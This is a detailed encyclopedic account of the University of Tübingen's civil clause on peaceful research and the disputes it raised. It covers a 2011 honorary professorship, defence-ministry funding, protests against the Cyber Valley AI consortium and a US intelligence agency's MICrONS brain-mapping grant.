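# The University of Tübingen's civil clause and the dispute over military uses of Cyber Valley's AI research

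## What Tübingen's civil clause says and how it was first tested, 2009 to 2013

The University of Tübingen, in the south-west German state of Baden-Württemberg, governs itself by a statute called the basic constitution (Grundordnung). Since 2010 its preamble has included the civil clause, a sentence committing teaching, research and study to peaceful purposes. From 2018 opponents of Cyber Valley, an AI research consortium in Tübingen and Stuttgart, cited the clause against research with possible military uses. A grant from a US intelligence research agency revived the argument in 2020.

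A civil clause (Zivilklausel in German) is a commitment by a university, or a rule in state law, that research and teaching serve peaceful or civilian purposes. Every civil clause faces the problem of dual use, which means that the same research or technology can serve both civilian ends and military or otherwise harmful ones. For example, software that recognizes objects in camera images can be used to sort parcels or find targets, and the person who writes it may have no say in how it is used.

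The German clauses go back to the University of Bremen. On 14 May 1986 its academic senate rejected any part in research with military uses or aims and called on members to refuse topics and money that could serve armament, according to the texts collected in Hochschulen für den Frieden's *Bestehende Zivilklauseln*. The word "could" covers much dual-use work. The senate reaffirmed the clause by a very large majority in January 2012, after months of debate, according to *Bremer Universität bestätigt Zivilklausel* (Streibl, 2012). A year later, twelve German universities had civil clauses and people at 21 or more others were demanding one, according to the press release *Erste umfassende Studie über Zivilklauseln an Hochschulen erschienen* (Universität Tübingen, 2013).

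### The wording

Tübingen's sentence is much milder than Bremen's. Its operative words, printed in the official gazette, Universität Tübingen's *Amtliche Bekanntmachungen* (2010), are "Lehre, Forschung und Studium an der Universität sollen friedlichen Zwecken dienen" (teaching, research and study at the university should serve peaceful purposes). The rest of the sentence says they should also enrich the coexistence of peoples and be carried out with an awareness that the natural foundations of life need preserving.

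*Sollen* can be translated as "should" or "shall", but "should" is safer here. In an operative paragraph of a German statute, lawyers usually read *soll* as a duty that applies in all but exceptional cases, which makes it weaker than *muss* (must) and stronger than *kann* (may). This *sollen*, however, is in a preamble, next to remarks about the university as a place of encounter and a source of ideas for society. The 21 numbered paragraphs that follow do not refer back to it, define a peaceful purpose, set out a procedure for checking one or impose a penalty.

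*Friedlich* means peaceful, which is a different test from civilian. It can be looser, because someone could argue that armies also keep the peace, whereas a civilian requirement excludes work for the armed forces because of who will use it. It can also be stricter, since a police force or an intelligence service may be civilian and still want research for purposes that few people would call peaceful.

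The words "at the university" limit the clause to what members of the university do there. Under the basic constitution, members include staff, students and professors whom the university appoints jointly with an outside research institute. The clause does not bind the outside institute or a company that works with the university. It also does not mention money, so it bans no funder, including the defence ministry, and an objection to a grant must be based on the purpose of the research. Bremen's senate, by contrast, told researchers which funds to refuse.

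Accounts differ on the clause's date, partly because it passed through several stages. The 2013 press release dates the senate's decision to take up a student demand for the clause to January 2010. *A Certain Way of Life* (2011), from the news site German Foreign Policy, dates it to December 2009. Students ended a long occupation of the university's largest lecture hall that month, but the demands listed in Universität Tübingen's *Jahresbericht 2009/10* concern fees, degrees and student representation and do not mention a civil clause. On 24 June 2010 the senate passed a complete new basic constitution with the sentence in its preamble. The state's science ministry consented on 13 September, and the constitution came into force on 1 October 2010, giving the clause whatever legal force it has. The university has since replaced its constitution but kept the sentence, which appears unchanged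 in the version published as Universität Tübingen (2023).

The Technical University of Darmstadt chose firmer language. The motion reproduced in *Eine Zivilklausel an der TU Darmstadt*, a document from the website of the student executive committee (AStA), commits research, teaching and study "exclusively" to peaceful aims and adds that they should (*sollen*) fulfil civilian purposes. It also directs the development and optimisation of technical systems, where an engineering school would face the question of military use, towards civilian use. The commitment to peaceful aims is stated outright, without a *sollen*.

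| | Bremen (1986) | Tübingen (2010) | Darmstadt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Senate resolution | Preamble of the basic constitution | Preamble of the basic constitution |
| Test | No military use or aim | "Peaceful purposes" | "Exclusively" peaceful aims, civilian purposes |
| Funding | Members should refuse money that could serve armament | No mention | No mention |

The two universities also differ in procedure. Darmstadt's motion came with guidelines for interpreting the clause, which resulted from discussions in 2011 and 2012, and researchers there have to answer a questionnaire about their projects. Tübingen had only the clause itself, without guidelines or a questionnaire.

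### The honorary professor

The first large dispute was over teaching. Tübingen made the diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger an honorary professor, and in the summer of 2011 he taught a seminar on international crisis diplomacy. Ischinger ran the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians, military officers and diplomats. He had also been state secretary in the German foreign ministry during NATO's 1999 war against Yugoslavia, one of the cases on his syllabus. *A Certain Way of Life* attacked him as an advocate of illegal wars and quoted him as saying of Afghanistan that German soldiers should dig fewer wells and shoot more. It also reported that students accused the university's governing bodies of breaching the civil clause by appointing him.

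In making this case, German Foreign Policy misquoted the clause by adding the word "exclusively", which is in Darmstadt's text but not in Tübingen's. With that word the complaint would be stronger, but still not obviously right, because the purpose of a seminar on the Kosovo war is to teach students about the war, whatever the teacher thinks of it. The university advertised that the seminar would give priority to students of peace research and international politics. The critics saw this as an attempt to pass off a supporter of military intervention as a man of peace.

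Andreas Seifert made a better version of the objection, writing about the affair in 2012 for Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), a Tübingen antimilitarist association. He objected to making a soldier or a military diplomat the lecturer, but not to inviting one to a class as a witness for students to question. He pointed out that medical faculties do not have patients give the lectures. However, this turns the dispute into one about academic qualification, which a university can settle without any civil clause.

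Supporters of the clause disagreed among themselves about Ischinger. Three Tübingen scholars, the political scientist Thomas Nielebock, the ethnologist Volker Harms and the ethicist Simon Meisch, organised a public lecture series on the clause in the winter of 2011/12 because of the conflicts that had followed its adoption. Dietrich Schulze, a prominent campaigner for civil clauses, had protested loudly that the professorship was incompatible with a civil clause. The organisers disagreed, and Schulze lost his invitation to speak. In 2012 the rectorate, the university's executive, had still not explained to the critics' satisfaction what qualified Ischinger to teach, and Seifert was asking for an answer.

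### Who checks, and who decides?

The series closed on 31 January 2012 with a panel on how to put the clause into practice. Seifert's report of the evening is a campaigner's account and unkind to the university's representative, Herbert Müther, the vice-rector for research, but it attributes specific positions to him. According to Seifert, Müther thought a written commitment was enough, and that if the university asked for more, researchers in doubt would relabel their projects as civilian. He argued that universities did only basic research anyway, and that publishing the results protected them from direct use by the military. He also said the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, was welcome at Tübingen both as a funder and in the classroom.

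Seifert answered most of these points. He argued that if researchers relabelled a project, their colleagues would be clever enough to notice. He called publication "no absolution", because armies and arms companies want research to give them an advantage over others, and that depends on who can use a result and how early. He also asked why a university that believed Müther's arguments had needed a clause at all. The argument about publication seems to me the weaker half of Müther's case, and the more important one for later. Openness prevents secret weapons work, but a partner who is better placed than anyone else to exploit an open result still has an advantage.

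On the panel, Wolfgang Neef, an engineer from the Technical University of Berlin, wanted standard questions for every project, with the faculties checking the answers. A complaints office was also suggested. The Tübingen theologian Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt preferred to use the clause to start early discussions with scientists about ethical limits, for instance in voluntary seminars. An ethics commission to examine projects did not win majority support on the panel.

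Then a member of the audience pointed out that Tübingen already had something like one. In the early 1990s, because of armaments research at the university, student and trade union representatives had pushed through a commission for technology assessment to examine the social consequences of research. The senate regularly appointed its members, but the commission had never met.

In 2012 nobody at Tübingen was responsible for checking projects against the clause or had clear authority to decide a disputed case. The rectorate, which runs the university, could have taken a position, and the senate could have set up a committee. But under the 2010 constitution, a decision that directly affects research needs a majority of the professors on the deciding body as well as a majority of the whole body. If two rounds of voting fail, the professors' majority is enough in the third. Students had brought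 the clause in, but under these rules they could not have enforced it against the professors.

### Money from the defence ministry

The next dispute began when the federal government planned a chair in Bonn named after Henry Kissinger, with five sixths of the money coming from the defence budget. The Green group in the Bundestag asked which other universities the defence ministry was funding. The government named 26, and Christoph Marischka reported for Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2013) that four of them, including Tübingen, had civil clauses. Tübingen was due to receive 66,000 euros in 2013 for defence-related medical research.

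The sum is small, and Marischka did not name the project. He based his argument on the federal budget, which allowed spending under that heading only where there was a "predominantly military interest" in the research. Parliament had therefore put the military interest in the medical project in writing. Marischka conceded that nobody could clearly establish such an interest in Tübingen's work on artificial intelligence and drones, which critics had long viewed with suspicion.

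The budget rule is good evidence of why the ministry pays but weaker evidence of a breach, because the clause concerns the purpose that the research serves. A study of how to treat wounds may serve soldiers first and civilians later. Under Tübingen's clause, the rectorate could argue that the purpose of the research was peaceful. It would have had a hard time defending the money under a clause like Dortmund's, which has reserved research for exclusively civilian purposes since 1991. Marischka expected a defence of this kind, perhaps the view he ascribed to Ischinger that military "peace missions" themselves serve peace, and he warned that it would leave the clause without substance. He quoted no reply from the rectorate. The closest thing to a reply is Müther's remark the year before that the Bundeswehr was welcome as a funder.

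The other three universities had the same difficulty. In 2011, Rostock had adopted almost the same sentence as Tübingen, and it took money from the budget line for defence technology, which is harder to present as medical research. In February 2013, Göttingen's senate had at least asked for a procedure in which researchers would notify the university's leadership of projects with a recognisably military purpose and the senate would receive an annual report.

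### Freedom of research and the commitment to peace

The main obstacle to a stricter clause is Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees freedom of research and teaching. The article does not give legislators a general power to restrict that freedom, so any restriction must be justified by another part of the constitution. A state university also has to respect its professors' basic rights. Opponents of civil clauses conclude that a senate majority cannot forbid a professor to work on a lawful subject just because it dislikes who might use the results.

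Supporters justify the clause by pointing to the commitment to peace in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. Its preamble refers to serving world peace, and Article 26 outlaws acts intended to disturb the peaceful coexistence of peoples, especially preparing a war of aggression. Tübingen's clause borrows the phrase "coexistence of peoples" from this wording. But Article 87a provides for armed forces for defence, so the ban on preparing aggression does not amount to a ban on research for the Bundeswehr. Supporters must also argue that a university may choose, as part of its self-government, to commit itself to more than the constitution demands.

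How far that step goes depends on what a clause forbids. Herzmann (2011), in *»Friedlichkeitsforderungen« an die universitäre Forschung als rechtliche Sackgasse*, asked whether demands that university research be peaceful lead to a legal dead end, and described civil clauses as prohibiting research that aims directly at military use or that others could exploit for it. Banning exploitable research is the more serious intrusion on research freedom. The Tübingen psychologist Niels Birbaumer told the 2012 panel that all good research is useful to the military. If he was even roughly right, such a ban would leave little to study. The constitutional lawyer Michael Sachs advised the University of Cologne's senate on a narrower proposal, which the senate rejected, according to the abstract of his *Grenzen der Forschungsfreiheit und Aufnahme einer Zivilklausel in die Grundordnung* (2013).

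Seifert thought the appeal to research freedom was naive. He argued that ministries and industry already steer research through funding programmes, and that Tübingen's leadership had deprived whole departments of resources in pursuit of federal excellence money, which intruded on research more than any civil clause could. This is a plausible description of how universities work, but it does not answer the legal objection, because a professor who fails to win a grant is still allowed to pursue the subject, which a prohibition would prevent.

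Tübingen's wording largely avoids the conflict because a "should" in a preamble does not prohibit anything. A rule in state law would have carried more authority than a university statute, but it too would have had to satisfy Article 5(3). At the panel in January 2012, Daniel Lede Abal, a Green member of the state parliament, did not rule out such a law. By then his party had led the state government for eight months, and he no longer considered the matter so urgent.

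## The campaign against Cyber Valley and the university's answers, 2016 to 2019

The disputes of 2011 to 2013 concerned one professor and a small grant. Cyber Valley raised the same questions again on a far larger scale, and the civil clause had never covered most of its members.

The consortium dates from 15 December 2016, according to Cyber Valley's *Frequently asked questions*, when the head of the state government, Winfried Kretschmann, his science minister, Theresia Bauer, and the president of the Max Planck Society, Martin Stratmann, signed a letter of intent with the other participants. The Max Planck Society runs research institutes across Germany, including three on the Obere Viehweide, a hill in Tübingen. The founders also included the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart and companies such as Bosch, BMW, Daimler, Porsche, Facebook and the vehicle parts maker ZF Friedrichshafen.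 Amazon announced in October 2017 that it would join. By the summer of 2018, Facebook was no longer listed as a participant.

The companies provided a small share of Cyber Valley's funding. Cyber Valley says they contributed 7.5 million euros to research groups from 2018 to 2022, compared with 165 million from all partners together, and also mentions two endowed professorships. Marischka and Wetzel report in *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz* that each company had to pay between 1.25 and 2 million euros into a research fund to take part. The seven companies they list would therefore have paid at least 8.75 million, which does not quite match Cyber Valley's figure. Only junior research groups can apply to the fund. Companies may propose topics, but academics have the majority on the commission that chooses the projects.

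Tübingen's civil clause covers what the university's members do there. Of the first ten Cyber Valley research groups, five went to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the two universities shared the other five, so fewer than half of the groups came under the clause. The Max Planck Society has its own rules on research freedom and research risks. Cyber Valley cites no civil clause for the University of Stuttgart. Companies and start-ups decide for themselves what to develop and whom to sell it to. Some people work for both a research institution and a company. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck institute, was also an "Amazon Scholar", an academic who works part-time for Amazon.

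### Drones and bread knives

Christoph Marischka of the antimilitarist association IMI published his case against the project, *Das Cyber Valley in Tübingen und die Transformation zum Rüstungsstandort*, on 6 July 2018, the day of the first rally. He predicted that if Cyber Valley achieved its aims, the region would become a centre of the arms industry, whatever the participants intended.

Marischka's argument started from the subject of the research, machine vision, in which Tübingen specialises. Machine vision software analyses signals from optical sensors, recognises shapes, movements and situations, and works out what to do next. Self-driving cars depend on it, and the pacifist association DFG-VK pointed out in *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen* that drones, combat robots and autonomous weapons do too. Marischka added that researchers in Tübingen had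 worked for years on automatic landing, route planning and swarm behaviour for drones. He supposed that their motives were mainly scientific and commercial, but he expected the military to be the first to use the results.

The critics' best evidence came from the military. Katrin Suder, who had recently left office as state secretary for armaments in the defence ministry, told a foreign policy journal in 2018 that whoever developed the best AI would gain an advantage in defence or even attack. A position paper by the German army's development office described dual-use products and the latest civilian research as the key to affordable and competitive systems. This shows that the army planned to use civilian AI, which could not be inferred from the similarity between cars and drones alone. It does not show that anything from Tübingen had ended up in a weapon. DFG-VK conceded that nobody in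 Cyber Valley was developing rifles, missiles or tanks, and that final proof of military use would come only when it was too late.

Two Cyber Valley representatives answered in the local newspaper, the *Schwäbisches Tagblatt*, in July 2018. Matthias Tröndle, a research coordinator, said they had no projects heading in a military direction. Tamara Almeyda, the consortium's coordinator, said, "We do not do military research," and added that many of the scientists actively opposed it. In *Cyber Valley*, Marischka (2018) asked who "we" meant, since the two could probably speak only for their own institutes and had said in the same interview that the companies made their own decisions.

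The newspaper's editor, Gernot Stegert, more bluntly called IMI's text a poisonous soup of unrelated things. He argued that basic research remains basic research just as a bread knife remains a bread knife, even if someone kills with it, and asked whether the Left party now wanted to ban all bread knives. This is a better reading of the civil clause than the critics allowed, because the clause is about the purpose of the work, and a possible misuse does not make a peaceful purpose warlike. But it is a poor answer to Marischka, because bread knives have no military importance comparable to that of machine vision, which he had not asked to ban anyway. Marischka was concerned with what happens when a region concentrates money, companies and talent on a technology that armies badly want.

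On 5 December 2018, six days after students had occupied a lecture hall, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems introduced a collection of frequently asked questions in *Häufig gestellte Fragen zu Cyber Valley* (2018). The university had its own FAQ page, which Marischka quoted in *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste* (2020). It denied that there was any arms research (*Rüstungsforschung*) in Cyber Valley, at the universities or at the Max Planck institutes, and said that the civil clause and the Max Planck Society's rules ruled it out. In the English version, Cyber Valley denies "military research", a broader term that would include, for example, medical work for the armed forces.

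The clause cannot guarantee that. It only says "should", it appears in a preamble, and it provides no procedure for checking projects. It also does not apply to Stuttgart, although the denial covers "the universities". The clause had been in force for more than two years when the defence ministry budgeted money for medical research at Tübingen in 2013. Cyber Valley's representatives had been more cautious in July, when they called a civil clause "well meant" but said that interpreting one raised practical and legal problems.

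In the same FAQ answer, the university conceded the point about dual use, saying that the results of basic research are usually unpredictable and can often serve destructive as well as useful purposes. It added that its researchers were committed to the good of humanity and the protection of the environment. The university was therefore relying on its scientists' intentions, which Marischka had said from the start would not settle the matter.

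Marischka replied in 2020 that critics had almost never alleged arms research. He wrote that their opponents had attributed the accusation to them in order to reject it with indignation. This is accurate for his own texts, which warn about what the region might become. It is less convincing for the campaign as a whole, since the July rally demanded "no cooperation with military and armaments" and the occupiers later wanted military research banned. Demanding a ban does not necessarily imply that such research is already happening, but a university will naturally respond by saying whether it is.

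### Partners with defence business

DFG-VK named three members of the consortium that were active in defence. It said that ZF was an important supplier to Germany's two big tank makers, Rheinmetall and Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, and that Daimler supplied armoured off-road vehicles and military trucks to the Bundeswehr and foreign armies. According to the protesters' leaflet that DFG-VK reprinted, Amazon ran cloud services for the CIA, was bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract called JEDI, and had sold its face-recognition software, Rekognition, to several US police and border agencies. The leaflet added that Germany's federal police stored body-camera footage with Amazon.

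Some of this has since changed. Daimler spun off its truck business in 2021, and the remaining company, now called Mercedes-Benz Group, is the one on Cyber Valley's current list. Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, worth up to ten billion dollars, and Amazon sued. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and a year later divided its successor among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021.

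In May 2018 Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, had assured the *Tagblatt* that the members did not support military uses of AI. Marischka called this dishonest because ZF was a member. Herbrich could perhaps have promised it for his own department, but not for ZF.

Under the wording of the clause, however, a partner's other customers do not make a Tübingen project any less peaceful. The partners matter because of what they may do with the results, and the two sides described this differently. DFG-VK feared that the public would lose all access to findings once companies or start-ups patented them. According to Cyber Valley, inventions belong to the researchers or their institutions, and a member company that wants to use one from the research fund has to apply and pay a customary licence fee. These terms give ZF and Amazon no automatic right to an invention, but they do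 not prevent a licensed invention from being used in a military product. DFG-VK complained that the contracts remained secret despite announcements to the contrary.

The protesters' list also included neighbouring firms that did not belong to the consortium. Syss, a Tübingen company, tests computer systems for the Bundeswehr by attacking them, and Atos, which had bought a Tübingen start-up, sells border surveillance systems. Airbus Defence & Space took part in a start-up centre that the European Space Agency had opened in April 2018 in the Reutlingen half of the local technology park. Cyber Valley's representatives rightly insisted that Cyber Valley and the technology park were not the same thing, but the consortium's start-ups were supposed to settle in the park.

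### The short way to market

In 2012 the vice-rector for research had defended Tübingen's mild clause by saying that universities did only basic research. Cyber Valley's representatives also called their work free basic research and denied that they were an extended development department for industry. This defence depends on some distance between research and products, but Cyber Valley said on its home page in 2018 that in intelligent systems the path from basic research to commercial use was often very short, and that start-ups drove the process. The Max Planck Society wanted to reach marketable applications "as quickly as possible".

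The civil clause applies to research at the university but not to companies that its members found to sell their inventions. Suppose a research group at the university invents a better way of tracking moving objects. A member of the group could found a company to sell it, which Cyber Valley says should preferably happen with ground-breaking inventions. The company could then sell to the Bundeswehr without anyone at the university having broken a rule. In April 2018 the Bundeswehr's Cyber Innovation Hub opened offices in Berlin to find useful technology among start-ups and adapt it for the armed forces.

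A Tübingen spin-off had already received military money. The biotechnology company CureVac grew out of a university research group in 2000, moved into the technology park in 2003 and later received more than 30 million dollars through two projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Many people would consider CureVac's work on vaccines and medicines peaceful regardless of who funds it. The case shows only that the university's rules did not restrict the company's choice of funder.

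Marischka concluded that rapid transfer tended to bypass public debate and technology assessment, the study of a technology's social consequences before people adopt it. The July rally therefore demanded an end to public support for projects that aimed at rapid use without such debate or assessment. This demand would have reached much further than the civil clause, since it would have applied to delivery robots as much as to drones. Cyber Valley's assurances did least to answer this objection, because they concerned what scientists did in their laboratories rather than what happened afterwards.

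Research organisations offer another way around civil clauses. In September 2018 Times Higher Education asked German academics how the clauses would affect a new federal agency that was to fund cybersecurity research for defence. Carlo Masala, a political scientist at a Bundeswehr university, expected the Fraunhofer institutes for applied research to take the money that universities could not. He joked that he liked the clauses because "my competitors are out". The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which runs the institutes, is now a partner in Cyber Valley. Another academic, Professor Boehnke, thought the clauses could stop universities from working with the agency if students' unions or other critics objected publicly. Public objection was about the only way to enforce a clause like Tübingen's.

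### Harm without soldiers

The early protest was as much about surveillance as about war. According to the call for the July rally, reprinted in Junge Welt's *Dokumentiert* (2018), AI research offered above all the potential for closer surveillance of the population and for military use. The call cited trials of face recognition and "intelligent" video surveillance in public places. One was under way in Mannheim, where a new state police law allowed it. The software came from a Fraunhofer institute that also analysed drone images for the defence ministry. Another appeal, *Gegen die Kontrollgesellschaft* ("against the society of control"), warned of automated scoring of applicants for jobs, flats or insurance.

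The civil clause does not easily cover this part of the criticism. A camera system for a railway station and a landlord's scoring software have no military purpose. Critics could argue that technology for controlling people is not peaceful, and the clause's wording leaves room for that, but the argument requires a definition of "peaceful", which the university had never provided.

The university and its partners answered by contrasting themselves with the United States and China, saying that Europe needed its own research so that European values could shape the technology. Cyber Valley points to projects on data protection and on preventing discrimination by algorithms, and says that ethicists from the University of Tübingen took part early on. Bosch's endowed professorship was to work on decision systems that cannot discriminate, which led Marischka to ask whether Cyber Valley was reinventing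 dice. The projects are a partial answer, because research on fairness can make automated decisions less arbitrary, but they do not address objections to having the cameras at all.

### From the rally to the occupation

The protest began small. In Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*, the alliance against Cyber Valley describes itself as a loose group of activists open to anyone interested. Members of the peace movement, the Left party and the student body called its first rally, on 6 July 2018, under the slogan "Against the sell-out of the city, the university and knowledge". They demanded that cooperation with the military end and that Cyber Valley disclose all its plans and structures. Soon afterwards, members of the alliance interrupted an event at which Mayor Boris Palmer and Schölkopf were presenting the project with no critics on the platform.

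On 29 November about 200 people demonstrated against research for "industry, surveillance and war". Afterwards students occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau, the university's main lecture building. Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning, arrived to teach and found the protest camp there. In *2018* (2026), Cyber Valley's look back at that year, he recalls that he took a while to realise the banners had something to do with him. He also recalls that the protesters seemed unprepared when he invited them to talk in front of his students. He concedes that he and his colleagues had never tried to tell people in the town what they were doing.

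One occupier, the politics student Maximillian Jan, told the Indian newspaper *The Hindu* that he wanted militarisation "neither of our university nor of our city". His examples included Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, but Google was not a member of Cyber Valley. The newspaper's report, reposted by Chinmaya IAS as *The Valley of AI draws the ire of students*, also quotes the mayor, Palmer, who said that the project had "absolutely nothing to do with militarisation" and that it was absurd to expect research never to bring commercial benefits.

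Germany's national student union, fzs, proposed that the European Students' Union (ESU) pass a resolution supporting the Tübingen activists. The resolution exists in two versions. The version in fzs' *Solidarität mit der Besetzung des Kupferbaus in Tübingen* (2018), written with help from the occupiers, says that ESU and the activists do not object to AI research in general but demand a ban on military and surveillance research and the disclosure of all cooperation contracts with private companies. ESU's *BM75* (2018), published on 6 December, omits that sentence. It still mentions partner firms in military technology, but its own demands are for public funding, affordable housing and open access to higher education. Neither version is a statement by Tübingen's elected student council, the Studierendenrat.

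Regina Ammicht Quinn, a Tübingen ethicist who became spokesperson of the Public Advisory Board set up after the protests, remembers the occupation as polite, with chess games in the afternoon and occupiers who moved their sleeping bags aside so that she could give a lecture on discrimination by algorithms. In her opinion, they "did not formulate any concrete demands" and expressed general worries instead. But the fzs version of the demands includes a ban on military research and the publication of contracts, both of which are concrete. She herself names "Amazon not in Tübingen!" as the main demand and mentions calls for transparency about possible weapons research. Her recollection fits the documents better when read with another of her remarks, that the occupiers raised no concrete problems that the university could easily solve. The rectorate could not keep Amazon out of the city, but it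 could have pressed its partners to publish the contracts.

Accounts also differ on how long the occupation lasted. Cyber Valley wrote in its retrospective that it ended in early December. Marischka and Wetzel, writing about a year after the events, say critical lectures continued in the hall until shortly before Christmas. Their date is more likely, since DFG-VK also describes weeks of workshops, talks and panel discussions. During those weeks, protesters also disrupted the re-election of the rector, Bernd Engler, and planted trees on the site meant for Amazon's research centre.

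Under pressure from the campaign, the university's leadership agreed to a panel at which Engler and two computer science professors debated representatives of the alliance in a packed lecture hall. Marischka and Wetzel call it the first time the two sides had met as equals.

### A clause for the technology park

In February 2019 the alliance held another rally and demanded that the university's civil clause also apply to the technology park, and so to the whole of Cyber Valley. The demand addressed a weakness in the university's assurances, which was that the clause did not bind companies. But the university could not grant it, because a subsidiary of the cities of Tübingen and Reutlingen ran the park together with a state bank, and the city of Tübingen was selling building land there. To bind the buyers, campaigners had to persuade the city council to write the condition into the contracts.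 Even then it would have applied only in the park, and not in Stuttgart or in a company's laboratories elsewhere.

In October 2019, when the city was about to sell land to Bosch, the Left group on the council moved to grant only a long lease, apply the civil clause, require Bosch to observe a collective wage agreement, and reserve half of the flats for people entitled to subsidised housing. Palmer replied that this would be "the immediate end" of Bosch's plans to come to Tübingen. He said that world-class AI research in Germany was possible only in Tübingen, and that the city therefore had a responsibility for tens or even hundreds of thousands of jobs across the country. Stegert commented in the *Tagblatt* that this sounded grandiose but was true.

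Palmer was answering four conditions together, so it is unclear from his reply whether Bosch would have withdrawn over the civil clause alone. A company with no plans for military work in Tübingen might have found that condition the easiest of the four to accept. It might equally have feared years of argument over what counted as peaceful, the difficulty that Cyber Valley's representatives had raised in July 2018. The city did not adopt a clause for the park, and by early 2020 Bosch was preparing to build a research campus there for up to 700 employees.

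On 14 November 2019, a council majority led by the Greens voted to sell Amazon municipal land for a development centre with up to 200 employees. Marischka and Wetzel report that the majority argued that, whatever one thought of Amazon's business model, only Amazon could give Cyber Valley the international appeal on which the city's future depended. Protesters sang, held up signs and stood in front of the mayor with a banner until the police pushed them out of the chamber. One man began to read aloud the passage in the army's position paper on AI about civilian research being the key, but police led him away before he had finished. The authorities later sent three of the activists penalty orders for trespass, which impose a fine without a trial, and all three objected. In December 2020, a court convicted the first and fined him 1,500 euros. The other two then withdrew their objections and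 paid.

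## The grant from a US intelligence agency, 2020

Until spring 2020, the critics argued mainly about how companies and armies might one day use Tübingen's research. They then learned that a US intelligence agency had been paying for some of it.

On 21 April 2020 IMI reported that a Cyber Valley research group at the university, led by the computer scientist Fabian Sinz, named the MICrONS programme as a source of funding. MICrONS belonged to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In a longer study on 15 May, Marischka added that Matthias Bethge, a Tübingen professor who studies vision in brains and machines, named the same funder on his laboratory's website.

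The funding had not been secret. News of the award in 2016 had listed Tübingen among the partners, and the researchers acknowledged IARPA in their papers. But it had played no part in the arguments of 2018 and 2019, when the university denied that there was any arms research in Cyber Valley.

### How the money reached Tübingen

IARPA gave a $21 million contract to a team led by the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, Texas. Baylor passed parts of the project on to partner universities, including Tübingen. The university's research database does not list Tübingen's share.

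Bethge's website dated his IARPA funding from 2015, the year the agency collected proposals. The database entry *IARPA-MICrONS* (University of Tübingen) covers a second phase of his project, from 15 July 2017 to 14 July 2019. Another University of Tübingen entry with the same title covers the third phase, which ran until 14 January 2021. Sinz's group named the programme as a funder from 2018. He said the project had started in 2016 and would end in 2020.

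Sinz stressed that Baylor had won the contract and that Tübingen was only one partner in a large consortium. However, the subcontract did not give Tübingen a project with its own aims. According to the database, Bethge's team was committed to the "goals and deliverables" of one of the programme's technical areas, in coordination with Tolias, and Sinz was machine learning coordinator. Sinz had written his doctorate under Bethge and worked in Tolias's laboratory in Houston before he returned in 2018 to lead the Cyber Valley group. Both groups were at the university, so this time the civil clause clearly applied.

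### Mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse brain

MICrONS was motivated by a weakness in machine learning. In *New funding opportunity*, IARPA's early 2015 call for proposals, Vogelstein described the best algorithms as brittle, whereas a brain can recognise a whole class of things after a single example. David Cox, a Harvard researcher in the programme, said that a computer needed thousands of pictures to learn to recognise a dog, while his daughter had needed to see only one.

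Vogelstein, who managed the programme, suspected that the explanation lay in circuits of a few hundred to tens of thousands of neurons. Scientists knew much less about such circuits than about single cells or whole regions of the brain. Many theories hold that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats the same basic operations from one stage of processing to the next. If so, studying a small, well-chosen piece of cortex would be enough to discover them.

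The researchers studied the part of a mouse's cortex that processes vision. They showed a mouse video clips of real-life scenes and recorded the activity of 76,000 cells. Then they removed about a cubic millimetre of the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices and photographed these with electron microscopes. They used the images to reconstruct the cells and the connections between them. They then matched the recordings to this wiring map, so they could see how cells connected in a particular way had behaved while the mouse was watching.

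Bethge's group then had to analyse and model the recordings. Such a model takes in the images that the mouse saw and predicts how each cell will respond. The group also had to apply the findings to machines. Its tasks included developing brain-inspired ways of learning without labelled examples and using "adversarial attacks" to make vision systems more robust. In such an attack, researchers alter an image slightly so that a program misreads it, in order to find and repair the weakness.

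IARPA tested the resulting algorithms at the end of each of three phases. They had to judge similarity in the first phase, sort things into classes in the second, and recognise objects despite changes in their appearance in the third. Because the agency also wanted methods that worked beyond vision, each team had to demonstrate its algorithm on data that people do not perceive with their senses. IARPA (2015) gave weather balloon measurements, financial prices and radio signals as examples. When a bidder suggested predicting the position of moving objects, IARPA replied that predictions based on video would not serve this purpose.

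According to *MICrONS*, IARPA's account of the finished programme, an algorithm informed by neuroscience first outperformed the state of the art in mid-2019. By the end of the programme, the teams had delivered pattern recognition algorithms that were less affected by noise when analysing difficult visual scenes.

The brain map attracted far more attention. In April 2025 the consortium published ten papers in *Nature* and related journals. John Ngai, director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative, a US government research programme that shared the costs, summarised them in *From the BRAIN Director*. He called the map the largest and most detailed wiring diagram of a mammalian brain so far, with 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers found wiring patterns specific to certain cell types and learned how some cells slow circuits down. The data are open to scientists everywhere, and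 the public has been able to explore them on the MICrONS Explorer website since 2021.

Sinz had moved to the University of Göttingen by then. *The visual system through the eyes of AI* (Reiriz Martinez, 2025) named him as the contact for research on computer models that let scientists try out hypotheses before testing them on live animals.

### What the university said and what IARPA wanted

The university and Sinz answered the criticism in the *Reutlinger General-Anzeiger* of 9 May 2020, from which Marischka quoted at length. The university said it had vetted the project before the funding began and found it unobjectionable. The vetting would have taken place in 2015 or 2016, before Cyber Valley existed. In the quoted replies, neither the university nor Sinz said who vetted the project or by what criteria, and the civil clause specifies neither.

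Marischka inferred from Sinz's career that leading people in Cyber Valley must have known about the grant by 2018, and he called their public statements at least insincere. The vetting supports his inference for the university, because somebody there had known about IARPA throughout the protests, but it does not show what the consortium's spokespeople knew.

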